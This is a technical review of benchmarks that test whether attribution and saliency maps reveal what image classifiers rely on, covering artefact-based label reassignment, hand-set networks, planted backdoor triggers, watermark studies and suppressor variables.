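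Even a clear result shows only that the network uses the artefact, and it may also use the bird. At $r = 0.5$ and near-perfect accuracy, the artefact must determine almost every label. The beak's shape could still change the class score slightly without changing the label, and attribution maps explain the score. A map could therefore be right to place some attribution outside the artefact, but not much.

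### Where correct attribution may fall

If every positive image has a watermark along its top edge and every negative image has one along its bottom edge, a network can classify a negative image correctly by detecting that the top edge has no watermark. A map that highlights the empty top edge is then right, but a test that treats only the bottom watermark as correct would count it as a false positive.

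Zhou and colleagues avoid this by taking the union over all classes. If $\phi_l(x)$ is the set of pixels in image $x$ that artefact $l$ would change, then attribution may fall anywhere in the joint effective region

$$\phi_\cup(x) = \bigcup_l \phi_l(x).$$

If only one class has a watermark, the region in the other class is where the watermark would have been. Zhou and colleagues criticise BAM for checking only the region of the object that is present, which can lead to rejecting correct maps.

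The union of an artefact's possible positions is most useful as a region when the artefact stays in roughly the same place. In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, the watermark moves around inside a rectangle, and the whole rectangle counts as the region. The dogs in BAM are large and placed at random, so the union of their possible positions would cover almost the entire picture, and every map would pass.

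### Four experiments with bird photographs

Zhou and colleagues collected 1,200 photographs per species from Flickr, choosing pairs of species that a classifier easily confuses. They used five artefacts: a blurred periphery, a darkened centre, a stripe with shifted colours, a stripe with random pixels, and a watermark with "IMG" and four digits. The networks were ResNet-34s with random starting weights. The attribution methods were the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, Gradient SHAP and LIME, which divides the image into segments, hides random combinations of them and fits a linear model to the resulting scores. For each map, they computed the share of all attribution, regardless of sign, inside the joint effective region.

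In the first experiment they trained 100 networks at $r = 0.5$, each on a random pair of species and a random artefact added only to the positive class. About 70% of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy and so had to rely almost entirely on the artefact. A correct map would put nearly 100% of its attribution in the artefact's region, whatever the region's size. No method did so consistently. SHAP came closest, with an average of 69% for regions that covered 40% of the image. A map of random numbers would put 40% there, so SHAP was only about halfway between a random map and a correct one.

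The maps usually marked a watermark better when it was present than when it was absent. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the networks detect the watermark and otherwise default to the negative class. A method such as LIME can also hide an existing watermark more easily than it can create a missing one. A developer who examines only negative images could therefore overlook a shortcut that the network relies on completely.

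The second experiment followed the same kind of network through training. As accuracy on the test set rises above 50%, reliance on the artefact must also rise, and so should the artefact's share of the attribution. That share rose most consistently for SHAP with the watermark. For the other methods and artefacts, the trend was weak or noisy. A developer could learn little from these maps about how much a network depended on the artefact at a given point in training.

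In the third experiment, Zhou and colleagues varied the visibility of the artefact but kept its region the same. For instance, the watermark's font ranged from 7 to 15 pixels, and the share of random pixels in the noisy stripe ranged from 2% to 10%. They used 100 networks, again at $r = 0.5$. Ideally, the share of attribution would stay high at every level of visibility, as long as the network used the artefact. Only SHAP with the watermark showed a consistent trend, and its share grew with visibility. This is the opposite of what a developer needs, because maps are most needed for artefacts that are hard to see.

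### When the bird becomes informative again

In the fourth experiment, Zhou and colleagues raised $r$ from 0.5 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. They trained 120 networks on pairs of similar species and pairs of clearly distinct species, and all exceeded 95% accuracy. Changing $r$ affected how well a network could do without the artefact, but the class frequency gap stayed constant because the artefact determined the new label at every $r$.

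For values of $r$ above 0.5 there is no single correct attribution, because a network can combine the bird and the artefact in many ways. Zhou and colleagues derive a lower limit from the Shapley value. They treat the artefact $M$ and the original content $O$ as two players who share the credit for the network's accuracy. If $a(\cdot)$ is the expected accuracy with only the listed features available, the artefact's value is the average of what it adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes second:

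$$v(M) = \tfrac12\big[a(M) - a(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac12\big[a(M,O) - a(O)\big].$$

Without any features, accuracy is 0.5. The artefact fixes the label, so a network with accuracy $p$ has $a(M) = a(M,O) = p$. The original content allows at most $a(O) = r$. The artefact's value is therefore at least $\tfrac12(2p - r - 0.5)$. Together the two players share $p - 0.5$, and dividing by this total gives the artefact's share of the credit:

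$$\bar v(M) \ge \frac{2p - r - 0.5}{2p - 1}.$$

For a perfect classifier, $p = 1$ and the limit becomes $1.5 - r$. At $r = 0.8$, the artefact adds 0.5 when it comes first and at least 0.2 when it comes second. The average is at least 0.35 out of a total of 0.5, so the artefact should get at least 0.7 of the attribution. If the bird contributes nothing, the artefact's share is 1.

| $r$ | Highest accuracy without the artefact | Smallest share for the artefact |
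|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.0 |
| 0.6 | 60% | 0.9 |
| 0.7 | 70% | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 90% | 0.6 |
| 1.0 | 100% | 0.5 |

With the watermark, SHAP's share clearly fell as $r$ rose. The plain gradient also followed the predicted range, but only on images that had the watermark. Zhou and colleagues saw no such trend for the other artefacts, even with SHAP, which is supposed to approximate Shapley values. The similarity of the two species' appearance also made no clear difference.

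In the last row of the table, where $r = 1$, a network can ignore the watermark and classify every bird correctly, yet the limit still requires the watermark to get at least half of the credit. This is because Zhou and colleagues define $a(M)$ by grouping images that have the same watermark and comparing the network's answer for one image with the label of another. At $r = 1$ all images in a group have the same label, so any perfect classifier gets $a(M) = 1$, even if it never uses the watermark. Zhou and colleagues call this consequence somewhat counter-intuitive and leave open whether it is reasonable. The limit therefore mixes how informative the watermark is with how much the network relies on it. The results at $r = 0.5$, where the network has no alternative to the artefact, are much stronger evidence against the maps.

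Zhou and colleagues advise developers to do a "dry run" before analysing a real classifier. In the dry run, developers train networks that must use certain known features, then check whether the planned attribution method highlights those features.

### Networks with weights set by hand

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) object in *AttributionLab* that even a carefully designed dataset does not determine which features a trained network uses. They cite the Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's term for the existence of many equally accurate models that use different information. For example, a network that separates squares from circles may need only the corners of the squares. Zhang and colleagues also trained a small network that ignored one of two objects, although either was enough to identify the class.

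This objection applies only partly to label reassignment. The accuracy limit rules out a network that ignores the "IMG" watermark, but not one that uses only the "M". The objection therefore matters when a benchmark requires every pixel of a feature to score highly, but much less when it sums attribution over the whole region.

To know the answer for every pixel, Zhang and colleagues set the weights of a convolutional network themselves. Each image contains four patches of different colours on a dark grey background, and the network has to name the colour with the most pixels. Its first layers detect exact colours. For a target colour $(R, G, B)$, small circuits of ReLUs output 1 if a colour channel has exactly the right value and 0 otherwise, and the detector combines them:

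$$C(r,g,b) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2\big).$$

$C$ is 1 if there are three matches and 0 if there are fewer. Further layers sum $C$ over the image, so the score for orange is the number of orange pixels. If orange has the highest score, each orange pixel contributes equally in favour of the answer, each pixel of another patch colour contributes against it, and the background contributes nothing.

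Trained networks often behave unpredictably on inputs unlike their training images. Zhang and colleagues imitate this by adding channels that respond to any unfamiliar colour and feed into the later layers through random connections.

They graded each map by its $F_1$ score, which combines the share of attribution that falls on relevant pixels with the share of relevant pixels that the map covers. A score of 0.5 was enough to pass. Most methods passed or failed depending on how Zhang and colleagues applied them. The table includes DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP that passes differences from a baseline back through the layers.

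| Method | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, Occlusion | With the true background colour as baseline | With a black baseline |
| LIME | With segments from the SAM or Quickshift programs | With segments from the Felzenszwalb program |
| DeepSHAP | When signs did not count | When it had to separate evidence for and against |
| Grad-CAM | On evidence for the class, with a blurred answer key | Not applicable to evidence against the class |

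Integrated Gradients used the usual black baseline, but the background had the value 20 in each colour channel, on a scale from 0 to 255. Although the two are hard to tell apart by eye, black was unfamiliar to this network and activated the random channels. A second network, also set by hand, counts white pixels on a black background, so the black baseline was correct. On that network, Integrated Gradients, DeepSHAP and LRP marked the relevant pixels almost perfectly. Nobody knows the right baseline for a trained network, so a bad map may be due to the baseline rather than the method.

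### Known rules and planted triggers

In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) train networks and then verify what the networks have learned. Their benchmark, SMERF, consists of small black images with up to three white objects (a letter A or B, a large box and a small box) at random places. There are twelve combinations of objects, and a rule assigns a label to each. One rule gives the label 1 to every image with the large box. Another uses one box if the other is present and the letter otherwise. They check accuracy separately on new images of each combination. Since some combinations differ in only one object, near-perfect accuracy on all of them shows which objects change the answer.

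When the label depended on a single object, most methods put more than half of their attribution on that object on average. The exceptions were the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Deconvolution and Guided Backpropagation. All methods did worse when an irrelevant object was also visible, because part of the attribution moved to that object even though the rule was the same. For rules that involved several objects, the only method that succeeded on every relevant combination was a variant of LRP, and it did so only for the rule that requires both boxes. Integrated Gradients, one of the better methods, highlighted essentially every object under every rule, so nobody could have recovered the rule from its maps. Using photographs of baseball stadiums as backgrounds made the results even worse.

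Other researchers plant a backdoor, a link between a trigger and a wrong answer. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, pasted a smiley face into one in every 3,000 ImageNet training images and relabelled those images as bullfrogs. The trained network classified 95.8% of new images with a smiley as bullfrogs. It relied very strongly on this rare feature because the smiley reliably predicted the label whenever it appeared. A feature's overall frequency can therefore be a very poor guide to its importance.

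Casper and colleagues planted four pasted triggers of this kind and tested 16 attribution methods on two networks, a ResNet50 and a VGG19. They measured how closely each map matched the area of the trigger and compared the results with those of an edge detector, which marks outlines in a picture without using the network. Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. The plain gradient, LIME and a few other methods beat it on average, but by modest margins. The comparison is somewhat harsh because it counts the whole patch as relevant, while a network may need only part of it. Occlusion also has an advantage because it works by covering patches of the image. Even so, a map that matches the trigger no better than an edge detector does is of little use to a developer.

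Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) add a second test in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*. Their benchmark, BackX, replaces the highest-scoring pixels with the same pixels from the clean image and checks whether the trigger still works. With a good map, restoring a few pixels is enough to disable the trigger. Of the nine methods they tested, those based on plain gradients tended to do best, while Integrated Gradients and its relatives were more stable across datasets. Grad-CAM was generally weaker. They did not test occlusion, LIME or SHAP, so their ranking cannot confirm occlusion's lead.

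Yang and colleagues also varied the share of training images with the trigger, which had only a limited effect on how much of the trigger the maps found. More visible triggers were not easier to find either, unlike in the bird experiments with SHAP and watermarks. They suggest this is because a network needs less fine-tuning of its weights to learn a clear trigger. Their backdoors worked on up to 100% of images, so these results apply to networks that already rely heavily on the feature. The results do not show how the maps change when a feature's frequency affects how much the network relies on it.

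### Newer benchmarks and the charge of artificiality

In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) place six kinds of geometric shape on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. They draw the backgrounds for all six classes from the same distribution. The background therefore cannot predict the class, so networks with about 99% accuracy must use the shapes. This method does not require changing any labels. Domeniconi and colleagues are more cautious about whether the networks use the whole shape, which they call a reasonable assumption.

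Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) present their software package, *XAI-Units*, as a collection of unit tests, the small checks that programmers run on single functions. The package includes both hand-set and trained networks. One pair of image tests comes close to addressing the question of class frequency. Shapes or dinosaurs appear on textured backgrounds, and either every combination is equally common or some objects appear more often with certain backgrounds. Lee and colleagues trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer, a newer design that compares all parts of an image with each other, on both kinds of data. The table shows the share of Integrated Gradients' attribution that falls inside the object and the networks' accuracy on test images.

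| Network | Data | Share inside the object | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Balanced | 95% | 86% |
| Convolutional | Imbalanced | 53% | 93% |
| Vision transformer | Balanced | 68% | 82% |
| Vision transformer | Imbalanced | 49% | 96% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the networks learned to rely on the background in the imbalanced data. That is plausible, but the change in the maps cannot prove it alone. The background was no longer useless for predicting the class, so attribution to it could be either correct or mistaken. The results for the convolutional network also varied much more between training runs on imbalanced data. Zhou and colleagues would expect this variation when each network can reach high accuracy in a different way. The transformer's lower share on balanced data is harder to justify, since only the object was informative about the class.

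*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) instead defines the correct pixels solely by how the data was designed. In one of its test sets, these are the pixels of a block-like shape that depends on the class. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) criticises several earlier image benchmarks for checking where attribution falls but not how large it is, or for comparing networks instead of grading each map by itself. The first criticism applies to the attribution share that Zhou and colleagues use, and the second applies to BAM's contrast scores.

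All forced-use tests can be criticized as artificial. At $r = 0.5$ a network learns nothing about birds, whereas a real shortcut appears alongside genuine signs of the class that the network could use instead. Hand-set networks are even less realistic. Zhang and colleagues admit that theirs does not fully resemble a trained network, and Lee and colleagues admit that results on hand-set networks may not carry over to the real world.

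Defenders answer that a method that fails under simple conditions should not be trusted under harder ones. Kim and colleagues regard SMERF's results as a rough upper limit on what to expect in practice. Zhang and colleagues argue that if a method is claimed to work for any network of a certain type, one counterexample refutes that claim. They do not say that a method that passes is reliable in general. Yang and Kim said much the same about BAM.

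But a method that fails on a hand-set network may still work on a trained one. In a test on tables of true-or-false values, Lee and colleagues built one network by hand to compute a logical OR and trained another to do the same. The mean squared error of gradient times input was 3.29 on the hand-set network and 0.07 on the trained one. In another test, where features cancelled each other out, Integrated Gradients had an error of 0.175 on the hand-set network and 0.060 on the trained one. Lee and colleagues suspect that training spreads the cancellation over many units, so that fewer gradients drop to zero. Bad results on hand-set networks therefore need to be checked on trained ones, and label reassignment, SMERF and the backdoor tests provide such checks.

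Zhou and colleagues, who defend forced use, concede that for $r$ above 0.5 any decline in the artefact's share as $r$ rises would be reasonable. Most real shortcuts are of this kind, and so is the 80/20 watermark on dogs and cats, where the animals alone are enough for good accuracy. For such data, label reassignment can show that some maps are wrong at the extremes, but it cannot determine how much attribution the shortcut should get.

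## The view that maps follow visual salience more than class frequency

Clark and colleagues vary how often the watermark appears in each class and check whether its map score changes accordingly, so they do not need to know how much attribution a shortcut such as the 80/20 watermark should get. They find that the score depends mainly on whether the test image has a watermark, which they explain by visual salience.

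### The watermark on the horse photographs

The claim that they test goes back to *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), in which Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues applied LRP to two classifiers for the 20 kinds of object in PASCAL VOC, a standard photo collection. One was a deep network pretrained on ImageNet. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises local edge patterns and feeds the summary to a linear classifier. Both recognised horses about equally well, but on one horse photograph the deep network's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector map highlighted a copyright tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, which nobody had noticed in years of using the collection.

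Besides the map and the tag's uneven spread over the classes, edited images also provide evidence that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag. When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag from a horse photograph, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, it found a horse there. Removing the tag left the deep network's output virtually unchanged. These edits, rather than the map, firmly establish that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, go further and write that in extreme cases a map can expose such a shortcut from a single test image. This is true only if the map would have looked different for a classifier that ignored the tag.

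The deep network offers some evidence that it would have, since its map left out the tag even though the tag was just as conspicuous in the input. The comparison is imperfect because Lapuschkin and colleagues used different variants of LRP for the two classifiers.

They also found an inconspicuous shortcut that people looking through the maps one by one had missed. After sorting many maps into clusters of similar ones, they noticed that the deep network recognised some aeroplanes by the padding at the image borders, which in these photographs was mostly plain blue sky. Changing the padding strongly affected the output.

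### Three training settings and five hypotheses

Clark and colleagues trained small convolutional networks in three settings, with a watermark on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats, with a watermark on 50% of both, and with no watermarks. The watermark was a pale Q-shaped logo with some text near the top of the picture, though runs with a variable position gave similar results. Each setting used five random splits of the data, with five random starts per split.

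They then made two copies of every test image, one with the watermark and one without, and computed maps with Deconvolution, Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and two variants of LRP. Each map's score is again the watermark's average absolute attribution divided by that of the whole image, so a score of 1 means the watermark's attribution is average for the image.

The 80/20 networks rely on the watermark, as shown by the fall in their AUROC from 0.92 to 0.79 on 50/50 images. The smaller fall, to 0.86, on images without watermarks makes sense because AUROC depends on how the images are ranked. Removing every watermark shifts all images towards "cat" together, so much of the ranking survives. On 50/50 images, the watermark pushes many cats towards "dog" and its absence pushes many dogs towards "cat", which disrupts the ranking more.

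Clark and colleagues set out five hypotheses about what drives the map score, each with a different expected pattern.

| Hypothesis | Expected scores in the watermark's area |
|---|---|
| Informativeness | Highest for the 80/20 networks, whether or not the test image has a watermark |
| Suppression | Much higher for 50/50 networks than for networks trained without watermarks, and slightly lower than for 80/20 networks |
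| Novelty | High only for watermarked images in networks trained without watermarks |
| Salience | High for watermarked images and low for the others, in all networks |
| None of these, or a mixture | No single pattern |

Under the informativeness hypothesis, scores should be similar with and without the watermark, because its absence from a fixed place is as informative as its presence. Clark and colleagues argue that maps would reflect what a network has learned only if the informativeness or suppression hypothesis were true, and would be useful for finding shortcuts only if the informativeness hypothesis were true.

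### What the scores show

The next table gives the mean scores across cats and dogs. The Laplace filter in the last row is an edge detector that compares each pixel with its four neighbours and does not use the network.

| Method | 80/20 networks, watermarked images | 50/50 networks, watermarked images | Networks trained without watermarks, watermarked images | All networks, clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
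| Deconvolution | 1.37 | 1.29 | 1.77 | 1.0–1.2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.85 | 1.68 | 2.38 | 1.0–1.2 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.83 | 1.67 | 2.32 | 1.0–1.2 |
| LRP-ε | 1.91 | 1.71 | 2.25 | 1.1–1.2 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.03 | 1.70 | 3.03 | 1.0–1.1 |
| Laplace filter | 1.69 | 1.69 | 1.69 | 1.1 |

These results are closest to the salience pattern. A visible watermark raises the score in every network, and clean images stay near 1 even in the 80/20 networks. The suppression hypothesis clearly fails, because the 50/50 networks have the lowest scores on watermarked images, not the second highest as it predicts.

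Clark and colleagues found that, across all three settings, the presence of a watermark in the test image explains between 45% (Deconvolution) and 67% (LRP-ε) of the variation in the scores. The difference between 80/20 and 50/50 training explains only 2% to 3%, although its effect is statistically significant for every method.

The figure of 2% to 3% understates the effect of training because the calculation pools images with and without the watermark. In these two settings, the watermark's presence accounts for 61% to 70% of the variation, so training could explain at most 30% to 39%. The effect of training is also larger on watermarked images, and pooling averages it with the smaller effect on clean ones. For Integrated Gradients, the two kinds of network differ by 0.165 on watermarked images and by 0.075 on clean images.

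The published means and standard errors allow a rough calculation for watermarked images alone. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the two mean scores and $s^2$ the variance within each setting, training explains the share

$$R^2 = \frac{(\Delta/2)^2}{(\Delta/2)^2 + s^2}.$$

For LRP-αβ, $\Delta$ is 0.33 and $s$ is about 0.34, which gives a share of 19%. The share is about 15% for LRP-ε, 11% for Integrated Gradients, 10% for Gradient SHAP and 9% for Deconvolution. Applying the same approach to the pooled images reproduces the published 2% to 3%, so the difference comes from the pooling.

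The class frequency gap therefore matters several times more than the headline figure suggests, but it still matters little for someone reading a map. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a random watermarked image scored in an 80/20 network will have a higher score than one scored in a 50/50 network about 67% to 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A developer usually has only one network and nothing to compare it with. An Integrated Gradients score of 2 could come from a network that relies on the watermark or from one trained without it.

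The high scores in networks trained without watermarks may not be false positives, because the watermark does affect these networks' outputs. Their AUROC falls from 0.90 on clean images to 0.87 on 50/50 images and 0.85 on 80/20 images. The watermark seems to push them towards "cat", because they do worst when most of the watermarked animals are dogs. A map that highlights the watermark may correctly reflect this effect, even though the networks have not learned a shortcut. The 50/50 networks are a clearer case of false positives. Their AUROC is about 0.89 with or without watermarks, yet four of the five methods give the watermark around 1.7 times the attribution of a typical pixel.

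Clark and colleagues concede that informativeness and novelty both play a part. Their claim that attributions are "largely independent of the actual model" is harder to defend, because training explains between 8% and 31% of the variation across all three settings, even in the pooled data and with identical test images.

### Inverted colours and the lightness study

The watermark both brightens pixels and adds edges. To separate these effects, Clark and colleagues inverted the encoding of the images, so that 0 stood for the lightest value and 1 for the darkest, and trained new networks. The inversion preserved the information in the images and the absolute output of the Laplace filter, and the networks performed about as well as before.

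With Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, the watermark now lowered the score in all three settings. Integrated Gradients gave lower scores in the 80/20 and 50/50 networks but showed no visible shift in the networks trained without watermarks. Only Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the watermark a higher score, as the edge detector does.

Much of this reversal follows from the formulas. Suppose the watermark brightens a pixel from 0.4 to 0.8. In the inverted encoding, the same pixel goes from 0.6 to 0.2. If the gradient stays the same, gradient times input doubles in the first case and falls to a third in the second. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero also multiplies by the input, Gradient SHAP also used a baseline of zero here, and LRP-ε is close to gradient times input in ReLU networks. Zero means white in the inverted encoding, so the inversion in effect replaced a black baseline with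 a white one.

For these three methods, the attribution follows the stored number, even though the watermark stands out equally to a human eye in both encodings. "Salience" is therefore not quite the right word. Clark and colleagues also conclude that raw intensity matters more than edges for most of the methods.

A different baseline might reduce the problem. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls the zero baseline "almost always wrong" for images and recommends a blurred or average image. Clark and colleagues deliberately kept the default settings because these often follow the advice of the methods' developers, they kept the study consistent with the work on the horse photographs, and real applications typically have no known correct attributions to tune against. Their results therefore apply to the methods with default settings, and tuned versions might behave differently.

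A second study changed the lightness of whole images. It used 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles from MSCOCO, with each pixel stored as hue, lightness and saturation. One setting darkened half of the animal images and brightened half of the vehicle images. Another darkened a quarter and brightened a quarter of each class, and a third gave all images the same medium distribution of lightness.

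Lightness was a stronger shortcut than the watermark. In the first setting, it identifies the class of every altered image but gives no information about the class of the others, so it carries 0.5 bits of information about the class, compared with 0.278 for the 80/20 watermark. Networks trained in this setting had an AUROC of 0.97 on similar images but only 0.64 when lightness no longer depended on the class.

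Darkness and brightness were equally common and equally informative, so a map that followed informativeness should have given the lightness channel equal attribution in dark and bright images. In all three settings, four of the five methods instead gave it more in bright images and less in dark ones. The pixel values again explain much of this difference. The mean lightness was 1/3 in darkened images and 2/3 in brightened ones, so if the gradients are equal, a method that multiplies by the pixel value gives the channel twice as much attribution in a bright image.

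Deconvolution was the exception. It gave lightness slightly more attribution in both dark and bright images when lightness had predicted the class in training, and showed no noticeable difference otherwise. A map that shows what a classifier relies on should behave this way. But deconvolution had also been one of the methods least sensitive to the difference between 80/20 and 50/50 watermarks, so its success may be specific to this task.

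### Statistical association and suppressors

The idea that a map should highlight only informative features has a formal version. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, required that highlighted features have an actual statistical relationship to the class. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, call this the statistical association property. If $e_j$ is the score of feature $x_j$ and $y$ is the class, then

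$$e_j \text{ indicates importance} \;\Rightarrow\; x_j \text{ and } y \text{ are not independent}.$$

A method may give a low score to an informative feature if the network ignores it, but it must not highlight a feature that is uninformative on its own. It may therefore highlight the 80/20 watermark but not the 50/50 one.

Suppressors cause many methods to violate this condition. The simplest case is the pair of pixels in which one records the animal plus the watermark's brightness and the other only the brightness. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse a more general version. The class $z$ is −1 or 1, and the two features are

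$$x_1 = z + \eta_1, \qquad x_2 = \eta_2,$$

where $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are normally distributed noise with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. Only $x_1$ contains the class. The best classifier computes

$$f = \alpha\left(x_1 - c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}\,x_2\right)$$

with a positive constant $\alpha$, and chooses the class by the sign of $f$. Because the two noise terms are correlated, subtracting some of $x_2$ removes part of the noise in $x_1$.

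With $s_1^2 = 0.8$, $s_2^2 = 0.5$ and $c = 0.8$, the factor in front of $x_2$ is about 1.01, so the suppressor gets a slightly larger weight than the only informative feature. The best classifier is right 97% of the time, compared with 87% for one that uses $x_1$ alone and 50% for one that uses $x_2$ alone.

Wilming and colleagues worked out what each attribution method does with this classifier. The gradient, Integrated Gradients, LIME, standard LRP and the usual form of SHAP all give $x_2$ a nonzero score. A method called Pattern does not, because it scores a feature by its covariance with the output:

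$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_2, f) = \alpha\left(c\,s_1 s_2 - c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}\,s_2^2\right) = 0.$$

Pattern succeeds because it takes the training data into account, whereas the gradient depends only on the network's function.

A high score for $x_2$ is wrong if "important" means informative, but right if it means that the classifier relies on the feature, since accuracy falls by ten points without $x_2$. Requiring statistical association therefore excludes $x_2$ by definition, whereas Yang and Kim or Zhou and colleagues would judge its importance by how the network uses it.

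Haufe and colleagues defend the demand by asking what people want to do with a map. In one example, $x_1 = y - x_2$, and the classifier adds the two features to recover $y$. If $x_2$ changes at its source, $x_1$ changes with it and the output stays the same. The output changes only if someone edits $x_2$ alone in the finished image. Similarly, a network that cancels a watermark well will give the same answer after the photographer stops using watermarks. A developer who sees the watermark on the map and retrains the network to ignore it gains nothing, and Clark and colleagues warn that performance may even drop. This is a strong argument for a developer who is looking for shortcuts.

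It is less clear how often the problem arises. Haufe and colleagues suggest that lighting, weather and objects covering part of the animal may be suppressors in photographs. Wilming, Budding and colleagues acknowledge that the practical effect of suppressors is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between applications.

### Suppressors in images

*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) extends the problem from two features to 64-by-64-pixel images. The images contain T-shaped and L-shaped figures made of four blocks, on a background of independent random pixels, smoothed noise or ImageNet photographs. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, so a background pixel beside a figure contains information about the noise inside the figure, and a network can use that pixel as a suppressor.

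One study tested 16 attribution methods on linear classifiers, fully connected networks and convolutional networks. In most cases the maps were worse on smoothed noise than on independent noise and placed more attribution outside the figures. When the figures could move and rotate over smoothed noise, nearly all methods did worse than the Laplace filter. No method was best overall. Two methods derived from Pattern did well on the linear problem but lost this advantage on most of the non-linear ones. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* has since proposed another extension of Pattern for non-linear problems.

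The three authors advise caution about the moving figures, which had to be very conspicuous before the networks could learn the task. Such conspicuous figures favour an edge detector. The results on smoothed noise are also ambiguous. If a network uses the surrounding pixels to remove noise, a map that highlights those pixels is correct about what the network relies on, but XAI-TRIS counts the highlighting as an error.

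One of the XAI-TRIS problems also shows a weakness in requiring statistical association. Every image contains a T and an L, each either brighter or darker than the background. The two match in brightness in one class and differ in the other. All four combinations are equally common, so each figure is bright in half of the images of each class, and neither predicts the class by itself. A strict requirement of association would therefore allow no single pixel a high score, even though the two figures together determine the class. *XAI-TRIS* avoids this result by also accepting features that the design of the data links to the class. *cc-Shapley* (2026) notes more generally that interactions can create information that no variable carries alone. So a recurring feature in photographs may be useful even if its class frequency gap is zero.

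### Do the maps depend on the network at all?

A more direct way to test whether maps depend only on the image is to destroy what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replace a trained network's weights with random ones, all at once, cumulatively layer by layer, or in a single layer with the rest left intact, and compare the new maps with the originals. A map that hardly changes cannot help anyone debug the network. In a second test, they train a network on shuffled labels, so that it has no real relation between image and class to learn.

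*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that Guided Backpropagation did badly in these tests because its maps hardly depended on the weights or the labels. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the maps from every method that leaves the gradient unmodified changed when the weights were randomized. For Integrated Gradients, the rank correlation between the original and new maps fell close to zero as soon as the last layer was randomized.

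This is consistent with the watermark study. Randomising the weights can completely change how a map ranks pixels, while bright pixels still get larger absolute scores on average because Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's gradients by its difference from the baseline. A method can therefore pass the randomisation test and still give a watermark twice the average attribution in every network. Passing shows that the weights affect some part of the map, but not that a particular feature's score reflects how much the network relies on it.

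The result of the test also depends on the data. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, used images that each contained two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. The maps highlighted whichever object determined the label and looked different from those of a random network. Even Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the test. These results are evidence against a strong form of the salience view, since only the task differed between the two networks, not the images. But the two networks also differed much more in what they relied on than networks from 80/20 and 50/50 training, which could all recognise the animals. Maps may therefore reflect a complete change of task but not a moderate change in class frequency.

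### Absolute scores and missing methods

The watermark study uses absolute scores, which may hide part of the effect of training. Suppose a 50/50 network cancels the watermark by adding one pixel and subtracting its neighbour, with attributions of 1 and −1. These add up to zero, which is correct because the watermark doesn't influence the answer, but their absolute values average 1. In an 80/20 network, the attributions should add up to evidence for "dog". Signed totals might separate the two kinds of network better than the published scores, and researchers could calculate them from the same maps.

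The score also compares the watermark only with the average pixel. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that the animals might get at least as much attribution per pixel as the watermark.

Three of the study's five methods, Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, depend directly on the pixel values, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent methods would be. The other two, Deconvolution and LRP-αβ, treat positive and negative signals differently as they pass them back through the network. The study did not test occlusion or the plain gradient, which has neither property. It also left out Grad-CAM, whose scores closely tracked the networks' loss of accuracy on the BAM benchmark. The conclusion may hold for Grad-CAM too, but results from five methods that score individual pixels cannot establish that.

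*Introduction to Computer Vision*, a textbook from September 2026, includes a small experiment with Grad-CAM. A network is trained on images where every automobile, and no cat, has a 5-by-5-pixel white square in the top left corner. The book reports that the network learns to use the square as a shortcut and that Grad-CAM highlights the corner even when the test image has no square. Clark and colleagues expected this result under the informativeness hypothesis but did not find it with their methods. Because the square separates the classes perfectly, the experiment does not show how Grad-CAM would respond to an 80/20 split.

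Haufe co-wrote the watermark study, *XAI-TRIS* and the theoretical papers on suppressors, so results from other groups are especially important. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) had already reported that maps can suggest a network relies on a misleading signal when it does not. By contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some methods can help detect unknown shortcuts. Casper and colleagues found that only occlusion consistently beat an edge detector, which also fits the salience view.

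The older view that heatmaps show which features are important to the model remains common. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, an April 2026 paper on correcting shortcuts, still introduces them this way. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, is more cautious. It recommends attribution for triage, debugging and initial audits, but not as a sufficient explanation of what happens inside a network.

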